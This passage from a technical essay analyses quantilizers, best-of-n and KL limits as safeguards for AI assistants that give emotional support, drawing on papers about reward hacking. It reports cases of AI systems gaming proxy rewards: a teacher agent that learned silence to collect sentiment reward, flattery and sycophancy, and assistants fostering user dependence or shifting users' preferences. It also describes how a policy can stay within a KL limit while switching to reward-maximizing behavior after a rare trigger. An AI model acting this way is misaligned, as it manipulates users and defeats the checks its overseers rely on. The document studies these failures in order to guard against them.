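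Selecting among drafts also compares well with retraining the model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* tests best-of-n against PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, on summarizing posts and on responding safely to harmful prompts. For each KL divergence from the reference, it estimates the highest average score that any method could reach. Best-of-n came close to that maximum for n from 1 to 10,000, while the trained models fell well short. A designer could therefore get most of the available gain in score without changing the imitator. However, the comparison used KL divergence, which is a poor measure of how often a system gives rare, harmful replies.

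### Replies that helpers rarely or never give

Everything so far compares the assistant with its helpers, but the best possible reply may be one that helpers hardly ever give. No value of q or n can produce a reply that helpers never give. If one helper in 10,000 would give the best reply, a 0.01-quantilizer gives it at most 1% of the time, even if it has a perfect score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage with a coefficient C, which is higher when coverage is poorer. C is the ratio of a reply's probability under an ideal policy to its probability under the baseline, averaged over the ideal policy's replies. If the ideal policy always gives the same reply, C is 1 divided by that reply's baseline probability. In the ten-reply example, the gentle challenge "How might it have looked to her?" has a baseline probability of 5%, so C is 20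 if that is the ideal reply.

They prove that poor coverage limits every method that samples from a baseline and ranks the samples with an imperfect score. Let ε be the score's root-mean-square error over the baseline's replies. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the baseline allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ · ε · √C.

If the typical error is 10 points out of 100, the possible shortfall is at least 11 points when helpers give the ideal reply 5% of the time and at least 25 points when they give it 1% of the time.

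The bound grows with C because a score can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare replies. If a reply makes up 1% of the baseline, the score can be 100 points off on that reply and exactly right on all others, and the root-mean-square error is only 10. Testing the score on ordinary helper replies would barely reveal the problem. More drafts make a good but rare reply easier to find, but they don't make its score more accurate.

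The main drawback of using human helpers as a baseline is that they rarely give some useful replies. An assistant might know about a drug interaction or a legal deadline that few friends or counselors would think of, and quantilizing would rarely let it mention it. Adding specialists to the baseline helps. If specialists supply a tenth of the baseline's replies and half of them would mention the deadline, the baseline probability of mentioning it is at least 5%, and a 0.1-quantilizer can mention it up to half the time. But the designer then also has to trust the specialists' other habits.

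### When more drafts make replies worse

Best-of-n uses a single number to control both how widely it searches and how strongly it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues show that its shortfall from the ideal is at most roughly

R · C/n + ε · √n,

where R is the maximum score, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good reply. The second grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a reply that the score badly overrates. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow in proportion to √n, so the second term isn't just an artifact of the proof.

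The score's average error on a quantilizer's replies is at most ε/√q, regardless of the number of drafts. For ε = 10 and q = 0.1, that limit is about 32 points, which is still large on a 100-point scale.

Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy called inference-time pessimism. The system generates a batch of drafts and uses their scores to set a cutoff. It then checks the drafts in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first it accepts. Drafts just above the cutoff therefore get almost no weight, whereas a quantilizer gives them the same weight as the top-scoring ones. The method approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. With the right penalty strength, its shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the lower bound, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of drafts grows.

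In experiments on math and chemistry questions, Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-n using 8,192 drafts. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open language model, on grade-school math by 12% relative to a single draft, while pessimism raised it by 4%. On competition math, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 20% and pessimism raised it by 10%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did better than pessimism, raising accuracy by 64% on grade-school math and 102% on competition math, compared with 53% and 91%.

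Caution thus helped when the score was poor and reduced accuracy somewhat when it was good. The comparison somewhat favored pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned its penalty but kept n fixed for best-of-n. These questions also all have right answers. Huang and colleagues did test open-ended instructions, which are closer to conversation, but that test was too small to distinguish the two methods reliably.

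Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how to find the point at which more drafts start to lower the true reward. They state a theorem that the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as the number of drafts, n, grows. For example, it may rise and then fall, or fall from the start. Their tuning method uses a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which the average true reward peaks.

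The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose replies in the bottom half of the score are poor, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, those between the 90th and 99.9th are flattery, and the top 0.1% are excellent. Under best-of-n, the chance of a good or excellent reply is 40% for n = 1, 61% for n = 3, 5% for n = 50 and 63% for n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The result does hold for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible if approval tracks quality up to some point and flattery beyond it, but a designer should check a range of values of n before relying on a single peak.

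Khalaf and colleagues also tested a proxy that matched the true reward except in its top 5%, where they reversed the relationship between the two. They generated 60,000 summaries of one post and compared best-of-n with a softer version that picks a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. With about 50 or more drafts, the softer version achieved about 10% higher true reward when its randomness was tuned. Best-of-n with 50 drafts returns one from the faulty top 5% about 92% of the time, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer would do so 50% of the time and a 0.5-quantilizer 10% of the time.

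A more realistic test used small reward models trained to predict the preferences of a larger one. Some ranked replies so badly that the best setting was no selection at all, which for a baseline of human helpers means plain imitation. Tuning the setting this way requires a trustworthy measure of true benefit, at least on a sample. If the judges who supply that measure also like flattery, the tuned system will select for flattery too.

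Sriraman and Block are less worried about best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the system's reply to one from the reference. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the score is wrong about only a small share of pairs. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, which their quantilizer avoids. In some cases, the quantilizer's shortfall in win rate is also many times smaller than the chi-squared method's.

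Win rate suits many chatbot evaluations because people usually compare replies instead of rating them on an absolute scale. But it is a poor measure of safety, because a reply that contributes to a death counts as one lost comparison, the same as a reply that is slightly too long. The helper baseline is meant to avoid rare, serious harm, so expected benefit is the more relevant measure here, and by that measure best-of-n with a large n remains risky.

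Improving the score would reduce the loss for all of these methods. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that under a KL penalty, averaging m reward models shrinks the loss from their errors in proportion to 1/√m, provided the errors cancel out on average. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias toward flattery that all the models share. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of replies that look unlike typical ones. A quantilizer can use either correction without loosening its limit on harm, because the 1/q bound holds for any ranking. But penalizing unfamiliar replies could also lower the scores of the rare good ones, which are already hard to reach with a helper baseline.

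## Long conversations and many users

The 1/q limit on expected harm covers a single reply, but a distressed user may exchange dozens of messages with an assistant. If the assistant quantilizes each reply separately, the whole conversation can be one that helpers would almost never have.

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given what came before. The user's messages have the same probabilities whether a helper or the assistant wrote the replies, so they cancel out of the density ratio. Each reply from the assistant can contribute a factor of up to 1/q. Over n turns, the density ratio can therefore reach

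(1/q)ⁿ.

With 20 turns and q = 0.5, this is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Suppose a user is complaining about her sister, and at each turn human helpers take the user's side half the time and otherwise ask a question that might change her mind. If taking her side always scores higher, the 0.5-quantilizer does it at every turn. Helpers would do so 20 times in a row in only about one in a million conversations. Each reply is ordinary, but a user who hears only agreement may end up certain that her sister is an enemy.

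The increase is this large only if the pattern is rare because it requires many separate choices. Faults found only in particular helpers increase much less. If 1% of helpers always take the user's side and the rest never do, the assistant's first reply takes the user's side 2% of the time. After such a reply, the baseline for the rest of the conversation comes entirely from helpers who always agree, so further quantilizing changes nothing. The assistant therefore agrees throughout 2% of conversations, only twice the helpers' rate.

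To keep every 20-turn conversation within a factor of 10, a designer needs q²⁰ = 0.1, or q ≈ 0.89. This is close to imitation, since it removes only the lowest-scoring 11% of helpers' replies. The table compares ways to quantilize a 20-turn conversation, assuming that scores are normally distributed and independent from turn to turn. Gains are in standard deviations of a single reply's score.

| Method | Highest density ratio of a conversation | Total gain in score |
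|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 at every turn | About 1,000,000 | 16.0 |
| q = 0.1 at one turn, imitation at the rest | 10 | 1.8 |
| q = 0.32 at two turns, imitation at the rest | 10 | 2.3 |
| q = 0.89 at every turn | 10 | 4.2 |
| Sampling from the top tenth of whole conversations | 10 | 7.8 |

Under the same limit, choosing among whole conversations gains nearly twice as much as filtering every reply lightly.

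### When harm adds up turn by turn

Taylor treats a milder case, in which a system makes a series of independent choices and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each. The single-reply limit then applies at every turn, and adding up the turns gives

expected total cost ≤ (1/q) × helpers' expected total cost,

however many turns there are. If helpers say something hurtful once in 1,000 replies, they do so 0.02 times per 20-turn conversation on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most 0.2 times. Someone who asks an assistant 20 unrelated cooking questions is close to this case.

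Taylor also warned that it can be very dangerous to assume that the total harm from a series of actions is the sum of the harm from each one. Her example is a program that buys or sells one share of stock every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as software. Every trade is ordinary, but one sequence could spell out a dangerous program. A conversation could cause harm in a similar way if each reply supplied one harmless step of a dangerous recipe. The harm would come from the combination, so limiting the harm of each reply wouldn't limit the harm of the whole conversation.

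### How early replies change the user

Independence is an even less realistic assumption for personal conversations, because early replies change what the user later believes, wants and approves of. At turn 15, the quantilizer's limit is relative to what helpers would say to the user as she is then. If the first 14 replies have convinced her that her family is against her, the limit is relative to what helpers would say to someone who already believes this, even though they would rarely have led her to believe it.

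Her approval also changes, and the proxy score changes with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings over three or more turns therefore always exposes him, although the original Bob would want it never to do so, even after he had become a conspiracy theorist.

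A quantilizer that ranks replies only by immediate approval has no incentive to accept the initial loss of 100 points. But Carroll and colleagues show that looking only one step ahead doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait raises a user's engagement right away but erodes trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead favors it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Flattery that feels good immediately is more like clickbait than like Bob's conversion, so a per-reply quantilizer would still favor it.

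*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a comparable problem in simulated diabetes care. A policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) chose insulin doses under a proxy reward that prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar to it dose by dose, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

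Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on unusual actions with penalties on the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. In the diabetes task, the base policy's true reward was about −73,000. The best action penalty gave about the same result, while the best occupancy penalty raised the reward to −48,000, close to the −43,000 of a policy trained on the true reward. In a traffic simulation, action penalties captured most of the available improvement, but Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no action penalty can guarantee an improvement in general. The two types of penalty are equivalent when a chatbot is trained on single replies, but the researchers expected them to differ once developers trained models over multi-turn conversations.

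### Quantilizing over whole conversations

A system can restore the original limit by choosing a policy for the whole conversation instead of choosing each reply. Suppose a company has imitators of 1,000 trusted helpers. Before the conversation starts, the system predicts how it would go with each helper and scores the predictions. It then picks one of the 100 highest-scoring helpers at random and imitates that helper throughout. Each helper is at most ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from all 1,000, so the expected harm is at most ten times what that draw would give, however long the conversation lasts and however the harms combine.

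To rank the helpers, the system must predict how this user will respond over many turns, which is much harder than scoring one reply. A poor prediction reduces the benefit but doesn't raise the limit. Choosing what to predict is a bigger problem. If the system ranks conversations by total approval, it favors helpers who would change Bob into someone easier to please. If one helper in 200 would do that, the 0.1-quantilizer could do it in up to one conversation in 20.

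The limit also depends on what counts as one conversation. A user who comes back every evening to an assistant that remembers her is having one long conversation. If the system picks a new helper each time, the density ratio can reach 1,000 after three evenings. Keeping the same helper avoids this, but then the system can't switch helpers when her needs change unless its original policy included a rule for switching.

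### Limiting how often users end up in each state

Another approach is to limit the situations that the assistant brings about. Vanessa Kosoy, who extended quantilization to sequences of decisions, calls the resulting policy "quantilal". A state describes everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, including the user's attitudes. Let T(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, and T_H(s) the share under the helpers' policy. Early turns can count for more than later ones. If U(s) is the score in state s, the quantilal policy maximizes

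Σ T(s)U(s) − η · max over s of [T(s)/T_H(s)].

The system maximizes its average score minus a penalty for the state it most overrepresents compared with the helpers. The penalty is η, a limit on the helpers' average hidden cost per turn, multiplied by the ratio of how often the system reaches that state to how often the helpers do. This accounts for the worst case, in which all of the hidden cost comes from that state.

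Suppose a user is always either independent, with her own judgment and friends, or dependent on the assistant. When she is independent, 1% of helpers' replies make her dependent, and when she is dependent, 19% of their replies make her independent again. In the long run she is dependent 5% of the time, which is the first rate divided by the sum of the two. Suppose also that replies that create dependence score highest and replies that end it score lowest.

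| Who replies | Replies that create dependence | Replies that end it | Long-run share of time dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 1% | 19% | 5% |
| Per-reply quantilizer, q = 0.89 | 1.1% | 9% | 11% |
| Per-reply quantilizer, q = 0.81 | 1.2% | 0 | 100% |
| Per-reply quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 2% | 0 | 100% |

At q = 0.81, no reply is more than 1.24 times as likely as it was among the helpers, yet the user eventually becomes dependent and stays that way. The damage comes mostly from the quantilizer leaving out the awkward replies that would have sent her back to her friends, which a limit on making replies more common doesn't prevent.

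Suppose the score averages 60 when the user is independent and 90 when she is dependent. With η = 2, the quantilal policy leaves her dependent 5% of the time, as the helpers do. Full dependence would add 28.5 points to the score, but the penalty would rise from 2 to 40. With η = 1, the penalty for full dependence is only 20, so the policy makes her dependent all the time. The switch happens at η = 1.5. Since nobody knows the hidden harm of dependence that precisely, a fixed limit on the ratio seems safer. A limit of 2, for example, keeps her dependent at most 10% of the time.

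*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy by solving a linear program, which is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the system spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make these shares consistent with how states follow one another and rule out states that the reference policy never visits. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

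That is manageable for two states but not for every possible conversation with every possible user. The program also requires the probability that each reply moves a user from one state to another, which nobody knows. A designer could use a few broad states, such as signs of dependence or isolation, and estimate them from users' messages, but broad states may hide harms. If each possible transcript is its own state, the ratio limit applies to every transcript, which is as strict as quantilizing over whole conversations.

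The quantilal policy's guarantee concerns hidden cost. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee about true reward, for a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true reward is at least

(1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. The requirement on r is demanding. If a system samples from the top tenth of what happens under the helpers' policy, χ² is 9. If scores are also normally distributed, the gain is 1.75, so the formula rules out a loss only if r is above about 0.81. For the top half, r must be above about 0.60. Approval ratings for emotional support may well be less accurate than that.

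### Comparing changes in users with trusted changes

A designer can also define the baseline by how people change instead of by what the system does. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for systems that choose content for users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They specify some "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspicious.

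They used two kinds of safe shift. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, her preferences develop as they would if she saw randomly chosen content, which approximates having no recommender. They measure the distance from a safe shift by how much more the user values the chosen content under the preferences she has developed than under the safe ones. The distance is large if she values the content mainly because the system has changed her preferences.

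Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users' choices were more predictable in some directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. Another recommender's objective gave equal weight to engagement, the content's value under users' initial preferences, and its value under randomly influenced preferences.

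| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under randomly influenced preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained only for long-term engagement shifted users' preferences away from their starting points and toward one region of the circle. Adding the safe shifts kept preferences much closer to their starting points but reduced engagement by about 30%. The improvement in the sum is not surprising, since the third recommender was trained to maximize it.

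A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users on 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each. A recommender trained against this model with safe shifts scored 15.52 with the actual simulated users, while one trained without safe shifts scored 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the manipulative recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company that relied on such a model could underestimate how much its system manipulates people.

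The test had no real users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately set it up so that manipulation would be rewarded. They also had to assume how preferences lead to choices. They expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for example because their beliefs about the world change.

Choosing a safe shift is hard even with perfect information. Judging replies by the user's initial preferences can trap her in them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A system trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

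A related method has worked for protecting an AI agent's own goals. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from a surprising new experience. It scores both forecasts by its current values and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. On the three robot-control tasks, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse, so staying with a safe starting point can greatly reduce performance. But the agent's starting values were a reasonable standard because its initial data contained no reward hacking, an advantage that a user in Charlie's situation doesn't have.

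Natural changes are not always a good standard either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system guided by the preferences he would have without its influence pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Forbidding the system from altering the natural course of his preferences would prevent this, but in most of their examples the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing. Each of the eight objectives they compare either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

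Good helpers may be a better standard for an assistant than inaction or random content. People go to a therapist to change, so a system that does a therapist's job but changes nobody has failed. A designer could measure how people's attitudes, friendships and reliance on help change after they talk with trusted helpers, then limit how much more common the assistant can make each kind of change. This is Kosoy's ratio limit with changes in the user as the states. It would allow ordinary therapeutic change and restrict changes that helpers rarely cause. The designer would also need to follow people for weeks or months, since transcripts alone may not show what happened to them.

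### Hundreds of millions of users

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. Suppose each has one conversation a week, and human helpers would do serious harm in one conversation per million. The helpers would then seriously harm 500 people a week. An assistant that quantilizes over whole conversations at q = 0.1 could harm up to 5,000 people a week, even though the risk to each person would be at most 1 in 100,000.

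The helpers' rate of serious harm would have to be below one in five billion conversations to guarantee an average of less than one serious case a week at q = 0.1. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15 billion conversations without serious harm, far more than any counseling service could record.

The average also leaves out how harms cluster. Human helpers make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one company's score affects every conversation in the same direction. Clustering would be worst if the company picked one helper's policy at random and used it for everyone. A separate draw for each user would be clearly better, because the expected number of people harmed would be the same but no single unlucky draw could harm a huge number at once.

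Some harms arise only when many people receive the same advice. Suppose all 1,000 customers of a small bank hear that it is in trouble and ask what to do. Helpers would tell 40% of them to withdraw their savings and 60% to wait. Withdrawing feels safer and scores higher, so a 0.4-quantilizer tells all of them to withdraw. This advice is only 2.5 times as common as it was among the helpers, and no single withdrawal hurts the bank. But suppose the bank fails if half its customers withdraw. If everyone follows the advice they get, the assistant causes the bank to fail every time, while helpers advising independently would cause it to fail less than once in a billion times.

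An additive cost can't represent this harm, because it assigns each conversation a cost that doesn't depend on the others. A limit on the joint behavior of all conversations would cover it, but it would be impractical. To keep every combination of 500 million conversations within a factor of 10, q would have to be within about five billionths of 1 for each conversation, and the assistant would then just imitate the helpers. A more practical safeguard is to track how often the assistant gives each kind of consequential advice and keep that share close to the helpers' share, which is 40% in this example.

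## Using a model that imitates human helpers as the baseline

A quantilizer needs many candidate replies to every message, and no company could get them from human counselors while a user waits. A working system would draw them from an imitator instead, so the limit on harm would be relative to that imitator. If I(r) is the probability that the imitator gives reply r, the proof for a single reply now shows that

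Σ Q(r)c(r) ≤ (1/q) · Σ I(r)c(r).

Suppose the helpers' replies do 1 point of hidden harm on average, but the imitator gives 1% of its probability to replies that no helper would give and that do 1,000 points of harm. The imitator's expected harm is then about 11 points per reply. A 0.2-quantilizer's expected harm can be up to five times its baseline's, so it can reach about 55 points with the imitator as the baseline, compared with 5 if the baseline were the helpers themselves.

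The usual way of training imitators does little to prevent this. It heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things helpers said, but barely penalizes it for giving some probability to things they never say. If an imitator gives 1% of its probability to such things but is otherwise perfect, the KL divergence that training minimizes is only 0.01. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system can match such an imitator exactly and still have an infinite KL divergence from the helpers, because it sometimes gives a reply that they never give.

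### Where an imitator could come from

The easiest imitator to build is a general language model with a prompt that describes a good counselor. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth, told Crisis Now that prompting a model to act as a therapist is the most popular approach in the field. But a prompt offers little protection by itself. RyanCarey (2021) noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a prompted model is like a quantilizer over human text with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. If one document in a billion contains the prompt, some continuations can be a billion times as common after the prompt as they are in human writing generally. The prompted model could therefore often write harmful things that people rarely write.

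Prompted models can also seem more like therapists than they are. *Move by Move* (2026) had language models take the clinician's next turn in real therapy transcripts. The models continued skill-building exercises that the human clinician had already started, but did not start any themselves. The clinician's earlier messages had been guiding them. An assistant talking to a new user has no such messages to follow, so a designer should test an imitator on conversations it conducts from the beginning. Quantilizing can't make an imitator start exercises if it never does so on its own.

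Fine-tuning a model on the replies of chosen helpers gives the designer more control, but the model also copies the helpers' faults. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), Jacobson's team trained the first version of Therabot on conversations from peer support websites, hoping it would learn to encourage people. When the researchers told it they were depressed, it answered that it wanted its life to be over. This was a terrible reply, even though it was a reasonable prediction of the next message, because people on such sites often describe their own despair. The team then trained a version on psychotherapy transcripts. The Daily Beast's *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot* reports that this version picked up therapists' bad habits, such as quickly blaming a user's problems on her relationship with her parents.

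Later training worked better. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 31% among participants with generalized anxiety. The researchers still considered clinician oversight critical. Jacobson had earlier told The Daily Beast that about one reply in ten was "weird". A 0.1-quantilizer gives no guarantee against a fault that common, although a decent score would filter out most replies that are merely odd.

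A designer could also start from an existing assistant, which is already fluent and knowledgeable, but training on approval may have made it sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger during RLHF, and proposes a correction that prevents training from increasing agreement with the user's stance. Quantilizing would multiply any increase that remained. If an assistant flattered three times as often as the helpers in the example of the distressed user, a 0.2-quantilizer built on it could flatter her 75% of the time instead of 25%.

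Using a version from before preference training may not solve the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of open models and concluded that it arises mainly in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example replies, with preference training playing a secondary role. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence on pretrained models conflicts, since one study found sycophancy in them but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. A designer would therefore have to compare any imitator's rate of flattery with the helpers' rate.

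### Prompting for a good person

Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* examines the prompted version in more detail. His sample prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and the model continues with that person's plan. But the prompt also fits people who wrongly believe they are good. For example, a counselor who tells every client to cut off their family would probably also introduce himself as a caring professional.

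A prompt can also specify an unusually capable person. That makes the replies more useful, but in Jermyn's view it also raises the odds of a bad outcome, as when a brilliant biologist invents something with unintended consequences. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more positive about this possibility. There is no reason to expect a model that only imitates people to exceed them, but one that predicts people might describe someone more capable than anyone in its training data. That could improve an assistant's coverage. For example, the model might predict a counselor who also knows about drug interactions, even if no counselor in the data does. But the limit on harm depends on how often such a counselor does harm, and nobody has a record of that.

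Drawing many samples, which corresponds to a small q, makes the problem worse because the system searches through increasingly unlikely speakers, some of whom resemble no real helper. Jermyn's most worrying example is a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human expert. He also thought the method takes too much computation for what it achieves, because selecting the best of 1/q drafts provides only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or about 3.3 bits for 10 drafts and 10 bits for 1,000. He concluded that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, since whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

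A commenter on the post objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems not built on human behavior, not safer than the model they sample from. This seems right for assistants, because the realistic alternative is more training on approval. The commenter worried more about whether the training distribution is safe than about the tradeoff between power and safety, and suggested training a second model on the filtered replies to save computation.

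Another commenter wrote that the guarantee disappears if there is no upper limit on the hidden cost of an action. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's proof strictly requires only that the average hidden cost under the baseline be finite. Experience with real helpers gives some idea of that average, but an imitator's average also includes replies that no helper has ever given, and helpers' records can't show how much harm those replies do.

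*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, which a third commenter pointed to, describes a different way to build a quantilizer. The designer trains a model on human behavior labeled with scores, then asks it for behavior that would score in, say, the top 5%, so one draft is enough. The post also suggests adding the system's own outputs to the training data, so that the standard gradually rises. To limit drift, half of the data could always come from humans.

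That safeguard is weaker than it looks. Suppose the highest-scoring reply has a baseline probability of one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer makes it ten times as likely. If the next baseline is half human replies and half quantilized ones, the reply is 5.5 times as likely as in the original baseline, and its probability then grows about fivefold with each round. After seven rounds, the quantilizer gives that reply 88% of the time. Gradual improvement did not reassure Jermyn either, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

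### Why an imitator leaves room for behavior no helper would show

Better training data would reduce these errors, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it can't eliminate them. They study an idealized Bayesian imitator, which predicts what the helpers will do by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe their behavior. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. The imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts what the helpers did.

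Any program that predicts the helpers well can be modified to behave differently after an event E that has never happened in the data, such as a user mentioning a drug that has just come on the market. The modified program pursues the highest possible score if E has happened and otherwise behaves as before. Both programs fit the data equally well, so the imitator gives the original more weight only because it is shorter. If the modification adds Δ bits, the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.

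The same addition works for every program, so the modified programs together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. Let M be the policy they all switch to. When E happens, the imitator's probability for any sequence of replies x is at least

I(x) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · M(x).

This is the main step in the proof of Theorem 1. It implies that M's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, even though M scores almost as high as possible. For Δ = 20, the bound is about 14 nats, the unit used when KL divergence is computed with natural logarithms. The extra length Δ depends on how simple the score and the event are to describe, plus a term that sets how close M comes to the maximum, but not on how safe the helpers are. A system can also imitate the helpers until E happens and only then use up its KL allowance.

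More training data helps very little. As the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a KL limit permits such a policy, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The imitator in the proof is impossible to compute exactly, and real language models only loosely resemble it. Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and they think its failure is a reason to be wary as real systems become more careful.

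### What the theorem means for a quantilizer

The inequality holds for every sequence of replies, not only on average, so M is never more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce a given sequence. A system whose density ratio to the imitator is limited to 1/q can therefore adopt M completely if q is 2^(−Δ) or less. For Δ = 20, this threshold is about one in a million.

At ordinary settings, a quantilizer does much better than a KL limit. If the modified programs hold one millionth of the imitator's weight, a 0.1-quantilizer that samples whole conversations follows M in at most about one conversation in 100,000. A KL limit of 14 nats would allow the assistant to follow M in every conversation. But the quantilizer still loses the original guarantee, because human helpers would never follow M.

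Filtering each reply separately is more dangerous. Suppose the imitator gives a weight of one in a million to a strange helper who always takes the user's side, while all other helpers do so half the time. A 0.5-quantilizer takes the user's side at every turn if that scores higher. The imitator treats these filtered replies as if a helper had written them, so each one doubles the odds that the conversation is with the strange helper. After 20 turns, the odds are about even. By then, about half of the imitator's predictions come from the strange helper, and they can include other things that only this helper would say.

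Other ways of measuring distance can be even worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are the highest-scoring ones, even with a perfect imitator.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. Mixtral also served as the reference for the teacher's behavior. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's KL budget for the whole conversation was either 10 or 20 nats.

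With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tended to answer an empty message from the teacher with another empty message, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget early to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral predicted silence anyway, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies and collect more rewards. With 10 nats, it used its budget in much the same way but couldn't fully enforce the silence.

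GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%, so more optimization made the teacher worse.

The 10-nat agent's behavior would be consistent with a perfect imitator if about one real conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰) looked like this. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even so few teachers would keep silent after a student says she didn't want to bother them. They base this on their judgment of what teachers do, not on a count from Mixtral's training data. They attribute the agent's behavior to Mixtral giving simple patterns more probability than people's actual behavior warrants.

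When the researchers doubled the conversation length but kept the total KL budget the same, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The average KL divergence per token had fallen, but the behavior was no closer to the base model's. Developers should therefore look at the total KL divergence over a conversation, which is also the relevant quantity for a quantilizer.

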